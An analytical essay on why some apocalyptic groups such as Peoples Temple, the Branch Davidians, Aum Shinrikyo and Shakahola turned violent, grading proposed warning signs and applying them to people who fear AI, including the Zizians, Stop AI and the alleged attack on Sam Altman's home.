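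The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo lived in communes under a guru, Shoko Asahara, who mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with predictions of Armageddon. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. Members had already murdered several critics and would-be defectors.

*200 years* (Oketch and Kithi, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 a Kenyan judge found Mackenzie and 28 others guilty of 191 murders. All but one of the victims were children. Mackenzie was sentenced to 200 years in November, and later that month another court convicted him of the manslaughter of 123 adults. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) quotes the magistrate, who said that Mackenzie had set "the order in which people were to die" and sent them to secluded places to fast. His lawyers are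 appealing against the murder verdicts. One defence lawyer asked why one person should answer for the choices of others, an objection that has some force for the adults but none for the children.

### Pressure from inside and outside

Wessinger sorts millennial groups by how they become involved in violence. Outsiders attack an "assaulted" group because they think it is dangerous. A "fragile" group starts the violence itself when internal troubles and outside opposition together threaten its "ultimate concern", the goal its members care about most. A "revolutionary" movement sets out to overthrow the existing order because it believes God or history requires it.

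She argues that a group awaiting catastrophe is likely to turn violent if it feels persecuted and believes it is failing to reach its goal. Jonestown fits this well because the settlement was failing before Ryan arrived, and his visit threatened to break it up. Aum fits too, because Asahara had demanded an impossible number of new monks and nuns and had claimed to be infallible, so his prediction of Armageddon had to come true. Heaven's Gate, an American group that believed in extraterrestrial salvation, is a milder case. In March 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves near San Diego, expecting to board a spacecraft. They had been ridiculed and their leader was seriously ill, but he had never forced anyone to stay, and the group had even paid some doubters to leave.

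The Branch Davidians are harder for the theory to explain. In 1998 Wessinger argued that they withstood a long siege without giving up on outsiders because they never doubted their goal. Everything the FBI did seemed to confirm Koresh's prophecies. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024), she thought they had probably changed from an assaulted group into a fragile one in their last eighteen minutes, after a tank had gassed a room full of women and children. She may be right, but if a group can become fragile eighteen minutes before its death, the category is more useful for explaining the violence than for predicting it.

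The sociologist Thomas Robbins and the psychologist Dick Anthony proposed a similar combination in a 1995 essay, *Sects and Violence*. Their internal causes are apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader whom no institution restrains, and an enclosed community whose members hear only one another. Their external causes are hostility, stigma and persecution. On this view, the internal features make a group volatile, and outside pressure can then trigger violence. This implies that a group with only the internal features or only the outside pressure will often stay peaceful.

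John R. Hall, a sociologist who had studied Jonestown, put more weight on the conflict between a group and its opponents. *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), which he co-wrote, traces how former members, relatives, journalists and officials join forces against a group, and how its members interpret each move as proof that the last battle has begun. The relatives' campaign against Jones, for example, led directly to Ryan's visit. Hall distinguishes this warlike pattern from a mystical one, as in the Solar Temple, where members hope to escape the world by dying.

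Hall's account can seem to blame the opponents, though Ryan had good reason to worry about the people in Jonestown. Shakahola is also an awkward case for Hall. Musambi (2026), in *Kenya cult leader found guilty of manslaughter of over 100 followers*, reports that Mackenzie's followers had moved to a ranch to evade scrutiny, and that investigators later found more than 400 bodies there. Hall could reply that earlier police attention had driven them to the ranch. But after they moved, the authorities interfered too little, and President William Ruto later accepted responsibility for the state's failure to prevent the deaths.

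David Bromley, another sociologist, describes how such conflicts escalate in *Cults, Religion and Violence* (2002), which he edited with J. Gordon Melton. A group and its opponents begin with latent tension, move to open disagreement, and may then come to see each other as dangerous. At any point either side can fight, compromise or withdraw, and most conflicts end without bloodshed. Occasionally one side concludes that its survival is at stake and that it can no longer tolerate the situation. Bromley calls what follows a "dramatic denouement", which may be a battle or a collective suicide.

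The siege at Waco could have ended differently at many points. Negotiators persuaded 21 children and 14 adults to come out in the first 24 days, but the FBI's tactical team responded to adults' departures by cutting off the electricity, blasting loud noise at the building or crushing vehicles, which discouraged others from following. Two Bible scholars then suggested in a radio broadcast a reading of Revelation under which Koresh could surrender. He promised to come out once he had written his own interpretation of the Seven Seals, and he had finished the first part three days before the final assault. Wessinger believes his promise, but the FBI had heard broken promises before, and nobody can now know whether he would have kept this one.

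Three years later the FBI tried a gentler approach with the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to replace the federal government with republics under biblical law. Agents took advice from scholars, including Wessinger, kept the siege quiet, and offered terms that let the Freemen continue their fight in court. The siege ended after 81 days without a death. Wessinger has a reason to think the advice worked, since she helped give it, and the comparison with Waco is imperfect because nobody had died before the Montana siege began. Still, the Freemen surrendered even though they had weapons, enemies and a theology of war.

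### Forcing the end

Unlike the other four groups, Aum made weapons for attacking the public. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), argued that Asahara predicted Armageddon and also wanted to force it to happen, so that a purified world could follow. Aum's doctrine made this easier, because members reinterpreted *poa*, a Buddhist term for transferring the consciousness of the dying, to mean that a spiritually advanced person could do victims a favour by killing them and sparing them bad karma. Lifton thought the attraction of weapons that could kill on a huge scale also mattered, because they made the fantasy of ending the world seem achievable.

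Scholars disagree about how much of Aum's violence this explains. The Canadian report says the group hoped the subway attack would start a world war and complete its prophecy. Wessinger, drawing on the work of Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, says the immediate aim was to prevent a police raid on Aum's communes. Both can be true, since a group may stockpile nerve gas for Armageddon and then use it against the police. But Aum began killing in 1989, when members murdered a man who wanted to leave and later a lawyer who opposed the group, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Those murders had practical motives, and the doctrine may have excused them as much as it caused them.

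People have also killed for a millennium they expected progress to bring. Wessinger had expected progressive millennialism to be peaceful until contributors to a book she was editing described Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved, and the Khmer Rouge, under whom about two million Cambodians died. She now regards both as revolutionary movements whose leaders believed in rapid human progress. Some historians would say that dictatorship and terrible farming policy explain most of these deaths without millenarian belief. Even so, these cases count against treating pessimism as the dangerous part of such belief. Wessinger also counts the Nazis among these movements. They believed in progress and claimed that Jews would destroy Germany unless Germans destroyed them first, which made genocide look like self-defence.

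### Movements that expected the end and stayed peaceful

The Millerites show that even predicting the end for a specific date may lead to little violence. Tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Some gave away property or left their crops in the fields, and hostile crowds broke up some of their meetings. They divided humanity into the saved and the lost as sharply as any group that later turned violent. But they lived among their neighbours, collected no weapons, and believed that God would bring about the end without their help. They also had no leader with much power to command them. William Miller was a farmer and lay preacher who accepted the October date less than three weeks in advance, after other preachers had spread it.

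The Branch Davidians descended from the Millerites through the Seventh-day Adventists. In April 1959, hundreds of people from an earlier branch of the same tradition gathered near Waco to wait for God to establish his kingdom. When it didn't come, most of them went home. Similar beliefs had existed for more than a century, and near Waco for decades, without a disaster like that of 1993. Koresh's authority, the guns and the federal raid might account for the difference, but the belief in an imminent end can't.

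Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end in several different years, including 1914 and 1975, and teach that God will destroy the wicked at Armageddon. Nazi Germany imprisoned thousands of them, and more than a thousand died. They still refused to fight for anyone, so neither persecution nor a belief that most people are doomed reliably leads to violence. Their teaching that only God may carry out the destruction probably does a lot to explain their nonviolence.

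The Church Universal and Triumphant, the group with the fallout shelters in Montana, looked more like the Davidians. It had a prophet with great authority, a remote ranch, hostile neighbours and guns. Two members, one of them the prophet's husband, had pleaded guilty to gun offences. But the authorities prosecuted the offences and didn't storm the ranch, and the group's members killed nobody.

The table compares the five violent groups with the Millerites and this church. The marks are rough judgements of what each group was like before its final crisis, so the killings don't count as evidence that a group had exempted itself from ordinary morality.

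| Feature | Peoples Temple | Branch Davidians | Solar Temple | Aum Shinrikyo | Shakahola | Millerites | Church Universal and Triumphant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Unchecked authority of a leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Humanity divided into saved and damned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
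| Duty to bring the end about | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exemption from ordinary morality | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Stockpiled weapons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Perceived persecution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

All seven groups divided people into the saved and the damned, so this feature doesn't distinguish the violent groups from the peaceful ones. The leader's authority distinguishes them better, although two peaceful cases are far too few to establish a rule. Most of the violent groups had no duty to bring about the end, perhaps because Aum wanted to remake the world while the Solar Temple and Mackenzie's followers wanted to leave it.

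### What ordinary believers want to do

Surveys can show how beliefs about the end affect people outside small, intense groups. In the 2012 poll that Levy cites, one in seven people across the countries surveyed believed the end was near. That suggests hundreds of millions of people held this belief, too many for it to be enough on its own to make people dangerous.

The most detailed evidence comes from Billet and colleagues' *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in all, then gave it to 1,409 Americans. It measures five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural power will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each person then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or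 unregulated AI. They rated how severe it was, how much of the harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget or imposing martial law.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who expected a divine end gave less support to prevention, while those who expected a near or human-made end took the risks more seriously. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

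An earlier American study also found signs of resignation. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found in 2013 that people who expected the Second Coming were less willing to support government action on climate change. Someone who thinks God has already fixed the date of the world's end has little reason to make sacrifices for the long term.

In Billet's study, people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action, such as martial law. This puzzled the researchers, since someone who welcomes the end might be expected to do nothing. Billet suggested to DW that people can put up with frightening threats if they think they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow. That would explain their tolerance of the risks, but not their support for extreme action.

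The study measured opinions at one time, so it can't show that the beliefs caused them. It also provides almost no evidence about violence. Supporting an enormous government programme is a political opinion, and a survey of 1,409 people would be unlikely to include anyone planning an attack. Its main use here is to show that different beliefs about the same event can go with opposite opinions. Knowing who or what someone expects to cause the end is more informative than knowing only that they expect it.

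### Warning signs and their critics

Police and intelligence agencies worried about the end of 1999, when many groups expected something to happen. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service named three factors behind violence: apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leadership and the actions of the authorities. It also told officers to watch for five early signs:

- more illegal activity, especially buying weapons;
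- humiliation, such as a failed prophecy or a leader's arrest on minor charges;
- a move to the countryside;
- increasingly violent language;
- a struggle over the leadership, or doubts about the leader's health.

The FBI's *Project Megiddo*, from the same autumn, concentrated on leaders. It said that violence by biblically inspired cults depended "almost exclusively" on the leader's whims, and that followers acted mainly to please him. Its other warning signs included a traumatic change in the leader's life and an inner circle with military experience. The FBI found very few specific threats but judged that violence to mark the millennium was as likely to occur as not, a forecast that almost no outcome could prove wrong.

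Many scholars disliked these reports. Eugene Gallagher, a historian of religion, argued in 2002 that the reports reflected the outlook of the anti-cult movement, which holds that cult members are irrational and that leaders manipulate them at will. The FBI did take its definition of a cult from a book co-written by Margaret Singer, a psychologist known for her theories of brainwashing. According to the newsletter Religion Watch, Jayne Docherty, who studies conflict resolution, thought the disagreement was more fundamental, because scholars of religion try not to judge the groups they study, whereas police officers distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate beliefs.

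The FBI's emphasis on leaders also fits poorly with its own experience in Montana, since the Freemen had no messiah. And if violence depends only on a leader's whims, outsiders' actions can make little difference, which is a convenient conclusion for an agency blamed for Waco. The Canadian report deserves less of this criticism because it warned that hasty action by the authorities could set off violence and that each side's response could provoke the other, which is close to what Hall and Bromley argued. Contact between scholars and the FBI had also improved by then. Michael Barkun, a political scientist who studies millennial groups, told Religion Watch (2002) that the two had been meeting regularly since 1999.

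A more basic problem with both reports, and with much of the scholarship, is that they choose groups already linked to violence. The Canadian report reserves the name "Doomsday Religious Movements" for groups that espouse violence, then looks for what they have in common. An article in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, similarly compares the Islamic State, the Red Army Faction (a left-wing German terrorist group) and other groups, and concludes that they are all "violent millenarians". *Millennialism, Persecution, and Violence*, which Wessinger edited, covers fifteen groups and sorts all of them into her three categories of involvement in violence.

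Anyone who studies only violent groups will find features that peaceful groups have too. All five of the leaders above claimed special religious knowledge, for example, but so have thousands of harmless preachers. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because after a massacre investigators search sermons, bank records and diaries for signs of trouble and usually find some. Nobody searches the records of a group whose members quietly went home. Wessinger acknowledges the problem and recalls that Melton reminded her several times that millennial movements are not necessarily violent.

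Comparisons that include peaceful cases are more informative but rare. In *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, Ebner and Whitehouse use statistics to look for links between political leaders' psychology and mass violence, but they do not study sects. In an earlier study, they and a colleague compared just fifteen manifestos, some by terrorists and others by non-violent authors. The terrorists more often combined a sense of oneness with their group with dehumanising language about its enemies and approval of violence.

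### How a perfect warning sign can fail

Even a feature that every violent group has may say little about whether a particular group will be violent. Suppose that one millenarian group in 1,000 turns violent, and that some feature, perhaps isolation, marks every violent group and 20% of peaceful ones. Among 100,000 groups, 100 are violent and 99,900 are peaceful. The feature marks all 100 violent groups and 19,980 of the peaceful ones, so the chance that a group with the feature is violent is

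100 ÷ (100 + 19,980) ≈ 0.5%

The feature makes violence five times as likely, but 199 out of every 200 groups that have it are still peaceful. Police who treated all these groups as threats would be wrong about almost all of them. If Hall and Bromley are right, the police might also provoke some of the violence they were trying to prevent.

The next table keeps the rate of one in 1,000 and varies how common the feature is. All the numbers are invented.

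| Violent groups with the feature | Peaceful groups with the feature | Chance that a group with the feature is violent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 33% |

Expecting a catastrophe is similar to the feature in the top row. Violent and peaceful apocalyptic groups both expect one, so the expectation can't be used to distinguish them. The bottom row describes a rare and specific feature, such as trying to make nerve gas. Half of the violent groups would lack it, but a group that had it would deserve immediate attention.

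Several ordinary features together are more informative than one. If a group had two independent features, each found in every violent group and 20% of peaceful ones, its chance of violence would rise to about 2.4%. With three such features, it would be about 11%. But the features are not independent, because a leader who moves his followers into a forest also gains more power over them. A long checklist may therefore count largely the same fact several times.

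The rate of violence is unknown, but the Canadian report allows a rough calculation. It cites an estimate that 400 of the world's 1,200 active cults expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. The best-known killing by such a group at that time was in Uganda, where more than 700 people died in March 2000 after the catastrophe the leaders had predicted for the end of 1999 did not happen. Counting only that group gives a rate of one in 400, or 0.25%. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low, since nobody had a complete list of groups and smaller crimes may have gone unnoticed.

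### Grading the predictors

The grades below are based on the cases and on how plausible it is that each feature causes violence. No feature is graded "strong", because nobody has followed a representative sample of millenarian groups to see which became violent.

| Feature | Main support | Main problem | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting catastrophe | Common in violent groups | Equally common in peaceful ones | Weak |
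| Division into saved and damned | Present in all five violent groups | Millerites, Jehovah's Witnesses and many large churches share it | Weak |
| Isolation | Jonestown, Aum, Shakahola | Monasteries and the Amish live apart peacefully | Moderate |
| Unchecked authority of a leader | Present in all five violent groups | Many obedient groups harm nobody | Moderate |
| Duty to bring the end about | Aum, revolutionary movements | Absent in four of the five groups | Moderate, for attacks on outsiders |
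| Exemption from ordinary morality | Aum's doctrine of *poa* | May excuse violence that has already begun | Moderate |
| Stockpiled weapons | Aum, Branch Davidians | Many peaceful Americans own guns, and starvation needs none | Weak for guns, moderate for chemical weapons |
| Perceived persecution | Present in all five violent groups | Jehovah's Witnesses responded peacefully | Weak alone, moderate with a failing goal |

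Isolation and a leader's authority probably matter most together. A leader's illness, addiction or paranoia mostly harms the leader if followers can go home and talk to their families. At Jonestown it affected everyone, because the settlement was deep in the jungle and many residents felt they had nowhere else to go. Isolation seems much less dangerous when the leader's power is limited. In a monastery, for example, the rules bind the abbot too, and superiors elsewhere can remove him.

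Exemption from ordinary morality is a more useful warning sign when it appears before anyone has died. Koresh claimed a divine right to have sex with other men's wives and with girls below the age of consent, and his followers accepted it. A group that lets its leader do what everyone else regards as a serious crime has lost one of the ordinary reasons to refuse his next order, though this doesn't mean Koresh's followers would have killed for him. Outsiders can also investigate such crimes without deciding whether the group's theology is dangerous.

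Weapons can be a sign of fear as well as aggression. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant apparently wanted guns to defend their shelters after a nuclear war. Aum Shinrikyo's hundreds of tons of sarin ingredients are much harder to explain as defensive. Weapons also attract the police, as they did at Waco, so a link between guns and deaths may partly reflect police actions.

A duty to bring about the end would alarm outsiders more than anything else on the list, and it is easy to confuse with a duty to prevent the end. The two can lead to similar conduct if believers think that only violence will work, as the Nazi example shows. Their beliefs about which means are permissible may therefore matter more than whether they want the world to end. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, are certain both that God will destroy the wicked and that they must not help him do it.

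## Whether those features appear among people who fear AI

Most people who fear AI belong to no movement, and the organised ones differ widely. AI safety researchers have ordinary jobs at companies, universities and government institutes. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, hold lawful protests and lobby politicians. The rationalist community is a loose network of perhaps several thousand people, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. A few small high-demand groups, which ask for great commitment and control much of their members' lives, have formed on its edges.

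The best known of these small groups is the Zizians, whom the American authorities link to six deaths. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, of firebombing the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. The table shows whether the groups and Moreno-Gama have the features that scholars associate with violence in millenarian movements, and repeats each feature's grade from the historical cases. The marks are rough judgements. "Alleged" means that the authorities say so and no court has ruled on it.

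| Feature (grade) | Safety researchers | Lawful campaigners | Rationalist community | Zizians | Altman suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting catastrophe (weak) | Many | Yes | Many | Yes | Yes |
| Division into saved and damned (weak) | No | No | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Isolation (moderate) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Unchecked authority of a leader (moderate) | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
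| Duty to bring the end about (moderate) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Exemption from ordinary morality (moderate) | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Alleged |
| Stockpiled weapons (weak for guns) | No | No | No | Alleged | Alleged |
| Perceived persecution (weak alone) | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

Researchers and campaigners who fear AI expect catastrophe but show almost none of the other features on the list. For example, a safety researcher who thinks an employer is endangering the world can resign and say so in public, as Jacob Coxon did, which nobody at Jonestown could do.

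Rationalists are harder to classify, because many of them live, work and date within the community. But they have no leader like Koresh. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays drew the community together, but Ozy Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that he is not involved in running it. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his admirers to do anything except read his fiction.

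Nobody in the table thinks they have a duty to bring the end about. Some AI enthusiasts come closer, because they think humanity ought to build its successors even if those successors replace it. They pursue that aim by founding companies and writing software, so the historical evidence gives little reason to expect violence from them either.

### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. From 2017, she and some friends tried to escape the rents by living on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. They were vegans, anarchists and transhumanists. They also believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. Outsiders named the group after LaSota. Her lawyers say she rejects the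 name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

LaSota attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches people to reason better, until its staff became worried about her and stopped inviting her. She and her associates accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's research institute of misusing donations, discriminating against trans women and ignoring animals in their pursuit of safe AI. In 2019 four of them protested at a CFAR retreat, some in robes and masks. The police mistakenly believed they were armed and arrested them. An anonymous rationalist then coined the name "Zizians" in a published warning that called the group a cult. By the time of the first killing, the group had been estranged from the main AI safety organisations for about three years.

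| Date and place | Who died | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot while several people were attacking him | Two alleged attackers face murder charges for provoking her death; trial due in January 2027 |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, shot at home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, faces murder, burglary and conspiracy charges; she denies involvement |
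| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, stabbed | Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, faces a murder charge |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, in a shoot-out | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

Two of the six dead were therefore associates of the group who were shot by people outside it. The evidence in the remaining cases is uneven. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania took three and a half years to charge Michelle Zajko in her parents' killings. The district attorney believes that she did not act alone but doesn't claim to know who fired, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). He said there is still no "smoking gun", according to Barmann's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been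 Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (2026). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have shot her mother and then himself. She is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the leader, faces no charge over any of the killings. Police arrested her in February 2025 with Zajko and another associate, Daniel Blank, after a Maryland landowner complained about people parked in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and of illegally possessing guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. A judge agreed to have her competence to stand trial examined. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent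 herself.

### What the Zizians were fighting about

None of the people who died worked on AI or for an AI company. If the charges are right, the killings arose from a dispute with a landlord, a family quarrel and a traffic stop. Lind had let members of the group live on his land, then sued them for unpaid rent. Prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. Michelle Zajko had been estranged from her parents, and the district attorney says they died hours after her mother texted her to try to make peace. Maland had stopped a car for an immigration check.

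Brennan thinks a doctrine connects them. In 2010 Yudkowsky published "timeless decision theory", a theory of how to act when other people can predict what you will do. Suppose you lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. If you always give in, a blackmailer who can predict your response will threaten you every time, and you will lose 10 on each occasion. If you always fight, he will rarely threaten you, perhaps once in 50 occasions, and your average loss will be only 2. You can therefore be better off always fighting, even though each fight is ruinous.

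According to Brennan, the Zizians took this to mean that they should always escalate when threatened. But the argument works only against someone who can foresee your response and is free to leave you alone. A landlord with unpaid bills will sue whether or not his tenants are committed to escalating. In the example, the tenants lose 10 by giving in and 100 by fighting, and fighting doesn't deter enough threats to make up the difference. So the mistake had little to do with AI, although the theory came from a community that was interested in such problems partly because of AI.

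Brennan is confident that the group's beliefs caused the violence, noting that members had argued for their version of decision theory for years beforehand. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to blame a leader's control over him. But Brennan calls this account of the group speculative because the group had no former members to ask. Rationalists also pride themselves on acting on their ideas, and may be too ready to attribute other people's conduct to ideas. Sleep deprivation, fear of the police and years of seeing almost nobody outside the group could make many doctrines look like reasons to fight.

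The isolation and the sense of persecution are easier to document. Members cut off old friends, sometimes for more than a year. After the 2019 arrests, they accused CFAR's employees of making false reports about them to the police, and sued the county over how officers had treated them. The court dismissed the suit. Michelle Zajko later claimed that the authorities had arrested the three in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut. This resembles the escalation John R. Hall found between religious groups and their opponents.

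Fear of AI explains part of the story, since LaSota probably wouldn't have met most of these people without it. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew the group, thought that believing the world was at stake gave every action great meaning, so that small quarrels seemed enormous and a gunfight seemed no more remarkable than an argument about washing up. But the group cared at least as much about animals, and few people would conclude from the killings that veganism makes people dangerous. The same caution should apply to fear of AI. Snyder had also turned against Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist. From jail he dictated a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he was no longer his follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it because he didn't want to reward a crime with an audience.

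### Harmful and harmless groups

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, and others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties won the trust of people who avoid journalists, but they could also make Brennan gentler on the community as a whole. Ten people is also a small sample, and Brennan withheld the names of some harmless groups for privacy, so readers can't check how those groups differ from the harmful ones.

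The most useful evidence comes from inside one organisation, Leverage Research, which set out to build a complete theory of human psychology. In some of its research groups, people analysed each other's minds in sessions of up to ten hours, and a trainer who broke others down in these sessions had panic attacks from her own sessions. Researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that seemed to pass between people, and many came to take the occult seriously. Eventually, factions fought each other with rituals. Other groups at Leverage stayed fairly normal, especially those with a practical goal, such as one that launched a cryptocurrency.

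These research groups belonged to the same organisation and the researchers lived together, so comparing them holds more constant than comparing the Millerites with Aum Shinrikyo. The comparison suggests that work with an outside result keeps people sane. However, troubled people may have preferred the groups that talked about psychology, and Leverage moved researchers who were doing badly between groups instead of dismissing them.

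Cases outside Leverage support the same conclusion. When Brennan asked what daily life had been like, people from harmful groups described endless tense conversations about each other's motives, including one about what it meant to eat the last chip. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, said they had learned to drive or found a first programming job. Members of harmful groups also tended to see few outsiders and have nowhere else to go. Leverage supplied its researchers with housing, meals, friends, therapy and a purpose, and some who left found themselves helpless. Rationalists elsewhere unintentionally added to the isolation, because people from Leverage had to defend the group at parties and stopped going.

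A dominant leader mattered less consistently. Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that took much of its philosophy from a role-playing game, had a leader who controlled its members and was accused of rape. One former member thought it was wonderful whenever he was away. But at Leverage, interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame. Neither group killed anyone, so these cases are better evidence about abuse than about murder, but they are a reason not to treat a powerful leader as a requirement.

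In Brennan's account, belief in imminent doom made people easier to recruit. Someone who thinks humanity may soon die out can find any career outside AI safety pointless, but few people have the skills to work in the field. Those who don't may join any project that promises to help, or spend years trying to fix whatever in their own minds is holding them back. Enormous stakes also make ordinary downsides look trivial. One interviewee said that "something, something dead babies" can justify a great deal.

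But the same belief was present at Benton House. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He became a programmer who now gives money to AI safety and global health. At Black Lotus, the overriding cause was the leader's supposed genius, which would benefit the world once his followers had cured his depression. An overriding cause seems to help harmful groups form, but it doesn't have to be AI, and Blume's case suggests that people can hold such a cause without harm.

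Brennan advises rationalists to distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, particularly those that conclude that hurting people is acceptable or that only one thing matters. The advice is sensible, but more awkward for the community than Brennan acknowledges. The case for AI doom is a fairly long chain of reasoning that ends in something of overwhelming importance, so anyone who follows the advice has to discount that case somewhat.

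### Stop AI and the threat to OpenAI

Stop AI is a small Bay Area group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. It is more confrontational than PauseAI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for doing so, but the group is committed to nonviolence.

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. Wired reported that the company had information that a man previously associated with Stop AI wanted to harm its staff. Stop AI said it had expelled one of its founders that week. According to the group, he had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money. The group had kept him from the money and warned the police that he might get a weapon to use against AI developers. No attack on the offices followed.

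Someone who believed AI would cause extinction does seem to have given up on peaceful methods here, and critics can fairly cite the case, though the quarrel over money complicates it a little. The rest of the group's response is more informative about Stop AI. Its founder lost an argument about money and lost his membership, and his own friends reported him to the police, whereas members of Peoples Temple or Aum Shinrikyo who feared what was coming had no way to overrule their leaders.

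### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document.

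The document is the strongest evidence that fear of extinction has led to violence. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that it discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". A Justice Department announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), describes it in more detail. The first part, titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join in. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself. According to the announcement, Moreno-Gama also admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman.

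Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under American law. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

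Moreno-Gama's public defender says that he is autistic and was having a mental health crisis, and that prosecutors have turned a vandalism case into an attempted murder to please a billionaire. By July she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported that he has a diagnosis that would let him apply for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, though the defence was not asking for it yet. Defence lawyers have good reason to stress illness and prosecutors to stress planning, and there is evidence for both. Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled from Texas with a list of targets, which took some organisation, but people with psychosis can make plans.

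Illness and belief are compatible explanations. Psychosis could explain why he acted at all, and fear of AI could explain why he chose Altman. Without that fear, he might have attacked someone else or nobody, and a trial is unlikely to establish which.

It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. She may have had nothing to do with it.

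His known link to organised campaigning is slight. PauseAI said that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He held no role in the group. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. His lawyer told the court that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to calm their rhetoric.

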